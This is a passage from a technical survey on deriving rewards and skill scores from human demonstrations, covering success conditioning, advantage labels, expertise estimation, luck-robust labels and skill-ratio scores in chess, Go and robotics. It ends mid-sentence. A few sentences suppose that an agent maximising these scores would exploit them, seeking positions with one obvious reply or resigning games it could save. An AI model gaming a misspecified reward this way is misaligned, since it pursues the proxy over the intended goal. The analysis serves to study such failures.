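Russo extends the result to tasks with many steps. If the model has learned the probabilities exactly, the success-conditioned policy is never worse than the demonstrators from any state, and its relative improvement is at least Var(Q) / V². He also proves that this policy solves a *trust-region* problem, meaning that, to a first approximation, it improves the most among policies within a certain distance of the original. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (π′ − π)² / π over the actions, where π′ is the new policy. Because of the division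 by π, raising the probability of a rare action counts as a large change, while dropping a common one counts as a comparatively small one. Popular reinforcement-learning methods such as TRPO also limit how far a policy may move, but the user chooses that limit, whereas in success conditioning it follows from how much the choice of action affects success in the data.

To a first approximation, the distance the policy moves equals its relative improvement. In the two-action example, both are 0.11. A developer can therefore estimate the improvement without running the new policy, by comparing the two policies' probabilities on recorded episodes.

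The method fails by changing behavior too little. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain, although enough data would show which action is better. Good actions that people seldom take also stay rare. If 1% of people take an action that always works and everyone else's choices work half the time, conditioning raises that action's probability only to 2%. Conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V, where V is the overall success rate, so the label has the most effect where success is rare but does occur in the data, as with winning games of NetHack.

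Russo's results are mathematical and were not tested on a trained model. All but one assume that the model has learned the probabilities perfectly. The results also assume that a single policy produced the data. If several people produced it, the model needs the earlier steps of the episode as input. Suppose only masters play a certain opening. They will often win after playing it, largely because they also play the rest of the game well. A model that receives the earlier moves can continue as those masters did, but one that receives only the current position may follow the opening with average play.

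### Whether a step went better than expected

A success flag covers a whole episode, so if a robot drops a bowl, picks it up and finishes the stack, the drop is recorded as part of a success. Labeling each step separately avoids this. The natural label is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive if the action was better than average and negative if it was worse.

The company Physical Intelligence built this idea into π*0.6, a 2025 *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. According to *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the method calculates how much a learned score changes between two moments of a recording and marks the step as positive if the difference exceeds a threshold. The policy receives the mark as text in its prompt, for example "Advantage: positive", and always receives the positive mark during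 deployment. If such a score is learned from episode outcomes, someone must still have judged which episodes succeeded, and the method spreads that judgement over the individual steps.

Wang and colleagues' own method, ALIGN, labels frames without using any outcomes. They train a classifier on pairs of frames from ordinary demonstrations, in which the robot makes fairly steady progress, to tell whether the second frame comes more than 30 frames (about a second) after the first. They then apply it to every recording, including the clumsy ones, comparing each frame with the one 50 frames earlier. A frame gets a positive label if the task appears to have advanced between the two, and a negative label if it doesn't, such as when the robot is fumbling for a dropped bowl.

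This replaces the reward with the assumption that good work looks like steady progress through a normal demonstration. The assumption would fail for a task in which a good worker has to undo a step or wait. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels measure local progress and are not calibrated advantages.

They tested the method on two real robots, one stacking three bowls in a given order and the other hanging a key on a hook. For each task they had 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately made mistakes and retried. Each policy had 30 attempts. The table includes a version of an earlier robot system, χ0, which also turns a learned score into positive and negative labels.

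| Training | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Cloning, with retries added | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels in the style of π*0.6, in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Labels in the style of χ0, in the prompt | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| ALIGN's labels, in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels, inside the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Adding the retries without labels made little difference, and adding them with labels helped in most cases. With 30 attempts, the standard error of each figure is up to nine percentage points, so many of the smaller gaps could be chance. The rows for π*0.6 and χ0 use Wang and colleagues' versions of those labelling methods, so they do not measure the performance of the original systems. The main comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the frames with positive labels, so it is unclear whether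 the negative examples contributed anything. Chen and colleagues' filtering test raised the same question for returns.

The last two rows use identical labels and differ only in where the label enters the network. One puts the label in the prompt, so it passes through the large vision and language part of the model before it reaches the part that produces movements. The other, ALIGN, puts it directly into every layer of the movement part. Wang and colleagues also measured how consistently the predicted movements changed when they switched only the label. The change was clearest with ALIGN, which also had the highest success rate. An accurate skill label can therefore be nearly useless if the trained network makes little use of it.

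A version with finer labels (forward, neutral and backward) did slightly worse at stacking bowls and much worse at hanging keys, where it reached 33.3% with the direct route.

### Skill inferred from the demonstrations

The labels so far all require some idea of what progress or success looks like. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use only the record of who produced which demonstration. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one best policy π* and that every demonstrator follows a diluted version of it. Where the actions are discrete, demonstrator i acts according to

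π_i(a|s) = ρ_i · π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i) / |A|

where |A| is the number of possible actions and ρ_i is the demonstrator's expertise, between 0 and 1. With four actions, of which the best policy always takes the first, someone with an expertise of 0.8 takes the first 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Someone with an expertise of 0 chooses at random.

ILEED is given neither the best policy nor anyone's expertise, so it searches for the combination of the two that makes the recorded actions most probable. It treats demonstrators whose choices fit a common pattern as experts and the rest, whose choices are more scattered, as novices. The estimate of the best policy then depends more on the experts. Expertise can also vary with the situation, so that one person is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, but in most of the experiments a single number per demonstrator worked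 just as well.

The data do not always show how expert people are. Suppose everyone chooses the first of two actions 70% of the time. The best policy may be a 70/30 mixture that everyone follows perfectly, or it may be to always take the first action, with everyone having an expertise of 0.4. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can find the right explanation if it has a suitable representation of the states and certain other conditions hold, but in practice it has to learn that representation too.

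In a small simulated world with moving obstacles, nine out of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 there, close to the maximum of 1, while ordinary cloning earned 0.18. The test favoured ILEED because Beliaev and colleagues generated the demonstrators' mistakes with the same formula the method assumes.

The results were less clear with human operators. Six people of varying ability had steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven selections of this data, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and the strongest form of cloning 61.6%. ILEED's advantage was 7 to 8 points when both operators belonged to the same quality group, 3 to 4 points when the data combined two groups, and zero on the full dataset. If the gain came from telling good operators from bad ones, it should be largest where their abilities differ most, so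 ILEED may have helped for some other reason. Each figure comes from three runs, so some of this pattern may also be noise.

Beliaev and colleagues also checked the expertise estimates against chess ratings. They took Lichess endgames with only kings and pawns left and sorted them into five groups by the players' ratings, without giving ILEED the order of the groups. The estimates rose in the correct order, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329 for the strongest, though the top two are practically tied. But each "demonstrator" was a fifth of the dataset, pooled by rating in advance, and ranking individual players from a few games each would be much harder. The correct order is still notable because weak chess players do not err at random, as the first Maia networks showed by predicting their mistakes.

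A method that infers expertise from agreement can go wrong when novices share the same mistakes. If most demonstrators make the same error, that error looks like the best policy, and the one person who avoids it looks like the novice.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that bad behaviour is random. They assume two policies, one good and one bad, and treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture with an unknown share of good behaviour. A classifier is trained to predict which demonstrator produced each pair of state and action. With known shares, its predictions could be used to calculate how likely each pair is to be good, because good behaviour comes mostly from demonstrators with a high share of it. Since the shares are unknown, the method starts with random ones, scores every pair and sets each demonstrator's share to the fraction of their pairs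 that score above 0.5. It then repeats the scoring and updating with the new shares.

This procedure can separate two kinds of behaviour but cannot identify which is good, because the two policies would fit the data equally well with their names swapped. Pan and colleagues therefore have an expert check five of the labels and reverse all the labels if most of those five are wrong. Checking only one label worked about as well. Without this small amount of outside information, the method could rate the worst demonstrator as the best. ILEED avoids the question by assuming that the more random behaviour is the bad kind.

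They tested the method on simulated robots. A well-trained agent supplied the good behaviour, and an early version of the same agent supplied the bad. When the six demonstrators' shares of good behaviour ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, over 99% of the pairs that the method labelled good were good. When all the shares lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the figure fell to between 43% and 79%, depending on the robot. The method's only source of information is the differences between demonstrators, so it is less accurate when they are all about equally bad. Further training, in which a new agent practised in the simulator, corrected most of these errors.

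Pan and colleagues then used the score as a training signal. With the wide range of demonstrators, a new agent that never received the real reward earned 6,085 points on a simulated four-legged robot. Cloning earned 1,342 and ILEED earned 1,428 on the same data, and the two did about equally well overall across the four robots. Comparing ILEED with Pan and colleagues' agent is unfair because ILEED could not practise in the simulator, but neither could cloning, so those two can be compared fairly. The most likely explanation for ILEED's result is that the bad behaviour came from a real, weaker policy, while ILEED assumes random mistakes. No human mixes two policies in this way either, and Pan and colleagues' data match their own assumptions as closely as Beliaev and colleagues' obstacle world matched theirs.

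### Luck

Labels based on the outcome of a single episode can mislead, because a bad decision can turn out well. Suppose a safe action always returns 6, while a gamble returns 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Every episode that returned 10 was a gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 10 will choose the gamble every time.

More data does not stop a Decision Transformer from choosing bad gambles. Paster and colleagues give an example with three actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1, while the other two are gambles that lose on average. Even with unlimited data, a Decision Transformer asked for a return of 1 would gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, because the records that match this request include the gambles that returned 1 but not the same gambles when they lost.

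Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can be relied on to deliver what someone asks for exactly when knowing the label doesn't change how likely the environment is to respond to the actions in any given way. The return breaks this condition in the safe-or-gamble example, because the gamble normally wins 20% of the time but wins 100% of the time among the episodes labelled 10. The condition always holds in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always lead to the same result. Paster and colleagues point out that most of the usual benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

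Their fix, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. A network first sorts the episodes into clusters. It is trained to choose clusters that help predict the agent's actions but don't help a second network predict how the environment will respond. The clusters should therefore reflect what the agent did and not its luck. ESPER then labels each episode with its cluster's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the example, the safe episodes are labelled 6 and all the gambles are labelled 2, whether they won or lost, so the safe action now has the highest label.

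The table shows what different labels lead to if the data contains both actions equally often.

| The model is conditioned on | Chance of the safe action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain cloning) | 50% | 4.0 |
| A return of exactly 10 | 0% | 2.0 |
| A return of 6 or more | 83% | 5.3 |
| A success flag drawn with probability return ÷ 10 | 75% | 5.0 |
| A cluster average of 6 | 100% | 6.0 |

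Russo uses the flag in the fourth row to turn a return into a success or failure without changing the goal. An episode that paid 6 counts as a success with a probability of 60%, so the chance of success is always proportional to the average payoff, and his guarantee of improvement holds. A threshold of 6 does slightly better in this case because it separates the actions more sharply. The safe action always passes, and the gamble passes 20% of the time. A threshold of 10 does much worse. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions, where moderately high thresholds help and very high ones favour actions whose returns vary widely and are low on average. Asking the model for the best return on record is therefore risky wherever chance affects the return.

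Russo's guarantee is consistent with Paster and colleagues' theorem. In the earlier two-action example, a policy conditioned on success succeeds 66.7% of the time. Russo guarantees only an improvement on 60%, so the policy can meet that guarantee and still fail in a third of the episodes when asked for success.

In Paster and colleagues' experiments, ESPER outperformed the Decision Transformer on three tasks involving chance. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer and 70% for CQL. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER averaged 0.99, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The paper gives the Decision Transformer's best result on this task as 0.8 in one place and no more than 0.2 in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. ESPER must learn a good model of the environment, which is not always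 possible, and its results vary with how the clusters happen to form. It also still needs the reward function because it averages returns.

Paster and colleagues do not discuss ratings, but their analysis explains why a rating is less affected by luck than a return is. They describe each cluster as a dataset that a distinct policy might have generated. A chess player's games are roughly such a dataset, and the player's rating is a kind of average over their results. If two equal players meet and one wins by luck, a label based on that game alone changes from loss to win, while the winner's rating rises by only 10 points with FIDE's usual K of 20. The label should be the rating from before the game, which luck in that game cannot affect.

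The average has to cover enough episodes. In the safe-or-gamble example, a gambler with a single episode looks better than a safe player one time in five. A gambler with five episodes averages 6 or more about one time in 17, and one with 50 episodes practically never does. Estimated expertise avoids this particular problem because ILEED and the scoring model from Pan and colleagues use only the actions people took, not the episodes' outcomes.

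Averaging also has a drawback, because a rating can distinguish the safe action from the gamble only if some demonstrators gamble more often than others. If every demonstrator gambled half the time, all of them would average 4 in the long run, and a model conditioned on that average could not learn that the safe action is better.

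## How is a score or reward computed from the model?

A trained skill-conditioned model gives a probability for every action at every skill level, and many of the chess models also predict the game's result. To grade behaviour, a researcher has to turn these outputs into one number per action. The researcher can use the action's log-probability at high skill, the difference between its log-probabilities at high and low skill, or the predicted result. Another option is to ignore the probabilities and train a network to rank behaviour.

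Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for three moves in one chess position. The logarithms here and below are natural ones.

| Move | Probability at high skill | Probability at low skill | Log-probability at high skill | Difference of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | −2.30 | −1.39 |

Both scores put the moves in the same order here, but they measure different things and often disagree.

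### The log-probability at high skill

The simplest score is log p(a | s, high), which measures how typical the action is of skilled performers. A model trained only on expert data can provide it.

Its weakness is that typical moves and good moves are not the same. If a position has five equally good moves and strong players choose evenly among them, each scores ln 0.2, or −1.61, worse than move B. A forced recapture that any beginner would find scores almost 0, the maximum. An agent trained to maximise the total would therefore seek positions with one obvious reply, whether or not it was winning.

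Under one assumption about the demonstrators, however, the log-probability is a sound reward. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) starts with a cloned policy π and a default policy p, called the prior, and defines the reward as

α · (log π(a|s) − log p(a|s))

where α sets the scale. If the prior is uniform over n actions, this is α times the log-probability plus α·log n. With α = 1, moves A, B and C get 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20, so the reward is positive for actions that the demonstrators choose more often than chance.

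The assumption is that the demonstrators maximise the true reward r minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The best policy for that goal is π(a|s) = p(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α). Here V(s) is the value of the state, and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′, where γ is a discount on the future. Taking logs gives

α · log(π(a|s) / p(a|s)) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s)

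The right-hand side is the true reward plus the difference in value between the next state and the current one. Adding such a difference is called *reward shaping*, and it does not change which policy is best, because the differences cancel over an episode, leaving only the value of the starting state. So if the assumption holds, popularity among experts measures quality.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used this reward to improve π0.5, a large robot policy. They froze the large model, trained a smaller policy on the reward and had the robot carry out the average of the two models' actions. The combination succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated tasks and did better than reinforcement learning with a reward for success alone. The method still relied on a written rule, because the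 simulator's success flag ended each episode.

The reward works only if the cloned policy falls back to the prior in states unlike the training data. Every action in those states then gets a reward of zero, while an unusual action in a familiar state still gets a negative one. Ordinary networks don't do this by default, so Scherer and colleagues used an architecture designed to. They also found that the reward was poor when computed from a network that predicted only corrections to the large model's actions. They think such a network learns the large model's errors rather than the demonstrators' behaviour.

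### The skill-ratio score

A model that covers several skill levels allows a comparison between them:

score(s, a) = log p(a | s, high) − log p(a | s, low)

This is the skill-ratio score, and Bayes' rule shows what it measures. Suppose an observer knows that the player is either strong or weak and sees them make move a in position s. Then

p(high | s, a) / p(low | s, a) = [p(a | s, high) / p(a | s, low)] × [p(high | s) / p(low | s)]

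The left-hand side is the odds after the move that the player is strong, and the last factor is the odds before it. The score is the logarithm of the factor in between, so it equals the change in the log-odds that the player is strong. If the odds start even, move A raises the chance that the player is strong to 67%, move B leaves it at 50% and move C lowers it to 20%. Scores for successive moves add up if the model takes the earlier moves into account, so ten moves like A multiply the odds by 1,024.

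The forced recapture now scores 0 because players at both levels make it. Five equally good moves also score 0 if both levels choose evenly among them. The score leaves out the odds before the move, so it counts only what the move adds, even if the position itself suggests that the players are strong. The user should set the opponent's rating to the same value in both terms, since people may play differently against stronger opponents.

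The same comparison is possible with diffusion models, which generate whole trajectories or images instead of one action at a time. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) extends the Bayesian calculation. Its robot assigns a probability to each combination of expertise level and possible reward function, and updates these probabilities as it observes a person working.

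### When the score measures quality

Evidence that a player is skilled is not automatically evidence that the move was good. The two coincide if the label is a success flag instead of a rating. Bayes' rule then gives

log p(a | s, success) − log p(a | s, failure) = log(Q / (1 − Q)) − log(V / (1 − V))

where Q is the chance of success after the action and V is the chance before it. The score rises with Q, so it puts actions in order of how often they succeeded in the data.

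With ratings, an assumption has to connect skill to quality. Suppose players at both levels choose each move with a probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the value of the move and β measures how reliably they prefer better moves. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very large β nearly always finds the best move. To turn these numbers into probabilities, we divide by their sum over all the moves, Z(s). The score is then

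(β_high − β_low) · Q(s, a) − [log Z_high(s) − log Z_low(s)]

The term in square brackets depends only on the position, so within a position the score orders the moves by their true value.

Suppose three moves win 60%, 50% and 30% of the time, and β is 10 for strong players and 5 for weak ones. Strong players choose the moves with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and weak players with probabilities of 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. The moves score 0.26, −0.24 and −1.24, so the gaps between scores (0.50 and 1.00) are exactly five times the gaps in winning chances. The score is zero at a winning chance of about 55%, between the weak players' average in this position (53%) and the strong players' (56%). Under this assumption, the score measures how much better a move is than the choice of a player between the two levels.

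Real players often violate the assumption, as do the players in the first table. If both levels agree about the value of every move and differ only in β, they must rank the moves in the same order. But in the table, the weak players' favourite move is C, which the strong players like least. C might be a trap or a natural-looking mistake of the kind that the first Maia networks could predict. In such a position, the score is still correct as evidence of skill, but it is no longer a multiple of the move's value.

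The derivation of the coherent reward works for any prior, so replacing the uniform prior with the low-skill policy allows for bad habits. The reward then becomes α times the skill-ratio score. This assumes that strong players behave as weak players would if they improved their results while being penalized for each change of habit. Weak players' preference for C is then not a problem, because it is part of the prior. But strong players must have made every change to increase the reward, rather than to follow fashion.

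### Why longer tasks are harder

In a task with a single step, Q is the reward for the action. In chess, Q also depends on how the player handles the rest of the game, so it differs between masters and beginners even if they have the same goal. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues build this dependence on expertise into their equations.

Suppose a sacrifice wins 70% of the time for strong players, who know how to continue, and 30% for weak ones. A quiet move wins 60% and 45% of the time, respectively. With β at 10 and 5 again, the sacrifice scores higher by (7 − 1.5) − (6 − 2.25), or 1.75. If weak players could continue as well as strong ones, the difference would be only 0.5. The score therefore exaggerates the advantage of the sacrifice, and a weak agent that followed the score would reduce its chance of winning from 45% to 30%.

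### Rewards from an agent that improves

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, handle later play explicitly, for an observer who watches one agent get better at a task. They assume that the agent improves in a particular way. It works out the value of each action on the assumption that it will go on playing its old policy π₁, and then adopts a new policy π₂ that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/α). Their formula for the reward behind this change is

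r̄(s, a) = α · log π₂(a|s) + αγ · E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at s′]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D_KL in the formula for Allie's search, and here it compares the two policies in the next state.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Because π₂ is proportional to exp(Q/α), α·log π₂(a|s) equals Q(s, a) plus a term that depends only on the state. Such a term amounts to reward shaping, so we can treat α·log π₂ as the Q of a shaped reward.
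2. An action's Q is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. To get the reward, we subtract the value of what follows under the old policy, γ·E[α·log π₂(a′|s′) − α·log π₁(a′|s′)], where a′ is the old policy's next action. The second logarithm is there because the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied.
3. Subtracting that expression is the same as adding αγ times the divergence in the next state.

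The reward thus includes a comparison of the new and old policies in the next state, which corrects for later play. It is not simply the ratio of the new policy to the old one. In a position like the one in the first table, the divergence would be 0.35 if the weak players were the old policy and the strong players were the new one.

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid world where the best possible score is 5.68. They gave the observer two exact policies, a random one and its first improvement, which scored only 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward reached 5.68. The observer then saw only 1,000 recorded steps from each stage of learning. It scored 4.68 after watching a learner that reached 4.18 by the assumed method, and 3.95 after watching one that improved in random jumps and reached 1.76. It scored 3.65 after watching a learner that used Q-learning, a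 standard method, slightly below that learner's 3.99.

The third test used simulated robots, with scores scaled so that the first policy the observer saw gets 0 and the last gets 1. The observer scored 1.54 on a reaching task, 1.40 with a running robot and 1.53 with a four-legged one. It could score above 1 because Jacq and colleagues had stopped the learners early, which left room for improvement. With a one-legged hopper the observer scored −0.99, far below where the learner started. They suspect that the hopper fell so often early in training that the method assigned a high reward to lying on the ground. In these larger tasks they also had to start the reward at the log-probability of the last observed policy, because otherwise the reward generalised badly to new states.

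Later work changed the assumptions about how the agent learns. People make mistakes and sometimes get worse before they get better, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) relies less on steady improvement. It assumes that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases its return, and looks for the reward that best explains those adjustments. The reward has to be a weighted sum of known features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Its method groups the recordings by stage of learning and clones one policy from each group, but it requires knowing the size of the learner's adjustments.

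*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer can infer without such detailed assumptions. The observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's latest action is best does nearly as well as the learner itself. But the paper proves that no method can reliably recover how much better one action is than another. For example, if a learner with three actions settles early on the best one, its behaviour gives no information about the gap between the other two. The observer can recover these gaps from how often the learner takes each action if the learner's choice probabilities approach values proportional to exp(β × reward).

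The same limit should apply to skill-ratio scores. Strong players outperform weak ones, which is some evidence about which actions are good, but a score of 0.69 measures how much better an action is only if exp(βQ), or something like it, describes how people choose. Skill-conditioned models also need another assumption because they compare different people instead of one person at different times, and today's 1100-rated players will not necessarily become like today's 1900-rated players.

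### Rare actions

Suppose the position in the first table has a fourth move, D, with a probability of 0.001 at high skill and 0.0001 at low skill. Adding D hardly affects the other three moves. But D scores ln 10, or about 2.30, far more than move A, although only 1 in 1,000 strong players would play it.

The main problem is that the model can't estimate such small probabilities well. If 10,000 players of each level had reached the position, these figures would correspond to ten strong players and one weak one choosing D. Two more weak players choosing D would reduce the score to 1.20. In practice, most middlegame positions occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Training also does little to correct errors in such small probabilities. If the true probability of D at low skill is 0.001 and the model estimates 0.0001, the error adds only about 0.0014 to its average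 loss on weak players' moves in this position, which would be about 1.09 even for a perfect model.

The usual fix is to score only moves above a minimum probability. The user might consider only moves that strong players choose at least a tenth as often as their most common move. In the example, this sets the minimum at 0.06, which excludes D and leaves A with the highest score, 0.69. Contrastive decoding, which applies a similar score to text, uses this kind of cut-off.

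The excluded moves still need a score if an agent will train on the scores. Giving them 0 would rank every excluded move, including the worst blunders, above C, which scores −1.39. They should therefore score below every move that passes the cut-off. This also penalises brilliant moves that few strong players find, so a score with a cut-off can't reward originality.

A milder fix is to add a small constant to both probabilities before taking the ratio. With a constant of 0.01, the four moves score 0.68, 0, −1.32 and 0.09. Move D is then treated as a move we know little about, rather than as a very good or very bad one.

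### Habits that come with skill

More data would solve the problem of rare actions, but the skill-ratio score has another fault that would remain even if the model's probabilities were exact. Any habit that is more common among skilled people gets a positive score, whether or not it contributes to their success. If strong players resign lost games sooner than beginners and the model treats resigning as a move, the score will reward resigning. An agent trained on this score could learn to resign games that it might have saved.

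*Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) helps explain why players who get better results can still have habits that don't help them win. A policy only has to favour better actions on balance to improve on another. Suppose weak players choose moves X, Y and Z 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, and strong players choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Move X wins 80% of games and the other two win 45% each. Strong players then win 62.5% of the time and weak players 52%, entirely because of X. But Y still scores ln 1.5, or 0.41, because strong players choose it more often than weak players do, even though it wins no more often than Z.

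If the developers know what causes a habit, they can make that cause an input and hold it fixed, as KataGo's human-trained network allows with the era of a game. Unknown causes still affect the score. Looking at results instead of probabilities is a more direct check.

### The predicted result at a stated skill

The result predictions of models such as Allie and Maia-3 give a score for a move that leads from position s to position s′:

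score(s, a) = v(s′; k) − v(s; k)

Here v is the expected result for the player who moved, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, as in the Elo formula, and k is the rating given to the model for both players. If the model predicts a 50% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a draw, v is 0.65. If a move lowers v from 0.65 to 0.60, it scores −0.05.

This score measures success directly, so a harmless habit gets about 0. But it depends explicitly on a rule for what counts as a good result, which the skill-ratio score used only indirectly, through the ratings. The user must also know what state an action leads to, which is trivial in chess but requires a simulator or another learned model in robotics. Most sensible moves change the expected result only a little, so small errors in the two predictions can outweigh the difference between them.

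Another way to estimate v is to have the model play both sides from the new position many times at the chosen level and average the results. This needs no separate prediction of the result, but it takes many games. If two moves each win about half the time and their win rates differ by two percentage points, each move needs about 5,000 games before the difference is twice its standard error. The model must also play as strongly as its setting implies. Without search, Allie plays well below its setting at the top of the scale, so its simulated games would understate what strong players can do with a position.

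The rating k should match the player who will continue the game. In the earlier example, the sacrifice scores higher with k set to master level, and the quiet move scores higher with k set to beginner level. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) tested this idea in team chess. Each side paired a strong program with a weak partner, a version of Maia trained on games by 1100-rated players. A coin flip before every move decided which of the two would play it. A strong program that doesn't account for its partner's skill may steer into positions the partner can't handle.

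One of their programs simulates the next two moves for every possible outcome of the coin flips. It predicts the other three players' moves using models of those players, estimates the resulting winning chances using the strong engine Leela, and chooses the move with the best average. A team with this program in the strong role scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela, although the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The program's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

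Another program searches ahead using only Maia's move probabilities and predicted results. It did best in "hand and brain", a variant in which the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. Its team scored about 60% against Leela's team, although the program lost almost every ordinary game to Leela. Maia playing without a strong partner scored only 40% against Leela's team, so being weak was not an advantage in itself.

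These evaluations were specific to the partner the program simulated. Hamade and colleagues paired the program with 23 models of individual players. The program simulated each player with the standard Maia closest to that player's rating, and the median score fell to 53.3%. Programs designed for the 1100-rated Maia lost when their partner was a version of Stockfish weakened to the same strength. Matching the partner's rating is therefore not enough if the partner makes different kinds of mistakes from the simulated one.

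### A score trained on rank order

The scores so far come from models that predict moves or results. Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, train a network to produce a score directly. Their *strength estimator* takes a position and a move and gives a number u, which should be higher for moves by stronger players. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which contestant i beats contestant j with probability

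e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_j))

This is the Elo formula in different units.

They used Go games from the FoxWeiqi website, with players in 11 ranks. At each training step, they draw seven positions and moves from every rank and average the seven scores. With the ranks numbered from the strongest (1) to the weakest (n), and ū_i as the average for rank i, the loss is

−Σ log( e^(ū_i) / (e^(ū_i) + e^(ū_(i+1)) + … + e^(ū_n)) )

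summed over i from 1 to n − 1. The loss is low if the strongest rank beats all the others, the next rank beats all those below it, and so on. With three ranks averaging 1, 0 and −1, it is 0.72. If all three averages are equal it is 1.79, and if the order is reversed it is 3.72.

The estimator averages the scores of a player's moves to predict the player's rank. It was over 80% accurate with 15 games per player, while an ordinary classifier reached 49% with 100 games. When trained on only the strongest and weakest ranks, the estimator still exceeded 80% accuracy across all 11 ranks, but it needed 38 games.

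These results are averages, so they don't show that the score of any single move is right. The loss compares moves from different positions, so the network can also give a move a high score because the position looks like one from a strong player's game. The skill-ratio score removes the evidence that comes from the position. In the opening, the estimator gave all ranks about the same score, probably because weak players can copy strong players' first moves. Good moves that everyone knows therefore get no extra credit here, just as they score 0 on the skill ratio.

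To handle rare actions, Chen, Shih and Wu added a twelfth rank below all the human players. They trained the network to assign this rank to real positions in which they had replaced the human's move with a random legal one. A random move is occasionally good, but the averaging reduces the effect of those cases.

They then used the estimator in Monte Carlo tree search to make a strong Go program play at a chosen rank. The search normally favours likely moves. The modified version averages a move's strength score over the continuations it has examined, then reduces the move's priority according to the gap between that average and the typical score of the target rank. A move can therefore lose priority for being too strong as well as too weak.

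The artificial rank made no noticeable difference to how well the estimator identified human players, but the search did not work without it. Every setting of the program played the same opponent, the 5-dan setting trained with the artificial rank. With that rank, the program's win rate fell from 73.6% at the highest setting to 4.0% at the lowest. Without it, no setting won more than 6% of games. The search kept examining moves that humans seldom play, for which the estimator's scores were unreliable, so a score that is very accurate on human play can still fail when a program uses it to choose moves.

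On average, the full system chose the same move as the human 51.33% of the time. An earlier method, which adjusts a program's strength by choosing partly at random among the moves it has searched, matched 42.56%. Most of that gap comes from the earlier method's randomness, since an ordinary search with no strength adjustment matched 50.35%. The version without the artificial rank matched the most, 52.87%, but it could not adjust its strength. In chess, the full system matched 47.25% of moves, the ordinary search 46.56% and the earlier method 40.21%.

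The search targets a given strength score rather than the highest one, so these experiments don't test the estimator as a reward for an agent to maximise.

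## Have such rewards worked in simulated control, video games and image generation?

Rewards learned from behaviour have mostly worked in simulation. On standard simulated robots, an agent trained on a learned reward can do about as well as one trained on the true reward, and in a racing game a learned reward produced more reliable drivers than a simple hand-written one. However, none of the studies below takes its reward from a single model with a skill input. The closest approach compares a model trained on weak behaviour with one trained on strong behaviour. The others use a ranking of the demonstrations, or recordings of chosen performers with no comparison between skill levels.

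### A reward from two diffusion models

A diffusion model generates data, such as images or trajectories of states and actions, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Given a noisy trajectory x, the model gives the direction in which to change it to make it more typical of the training data. This direction is the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the trajectory's probability, which the model does not give directly.

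The skill-ratio score needs probabilities, but the directions are enough to recover it. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, start with a base model of ordinary or poor behaviour and an expert model of good behaviour. The difference between their directions is

∇log p_expert(x) − ∇log p_base(x) = ∇log [p_expert(x) / p_base(x)]

The right-hand side is the gradient of the skill-ratio score for the whole trajectory. Nuti and colleagues therefore train a third network, the reward network, which takes a trajectory and outputs one number. Each training step works as follows:

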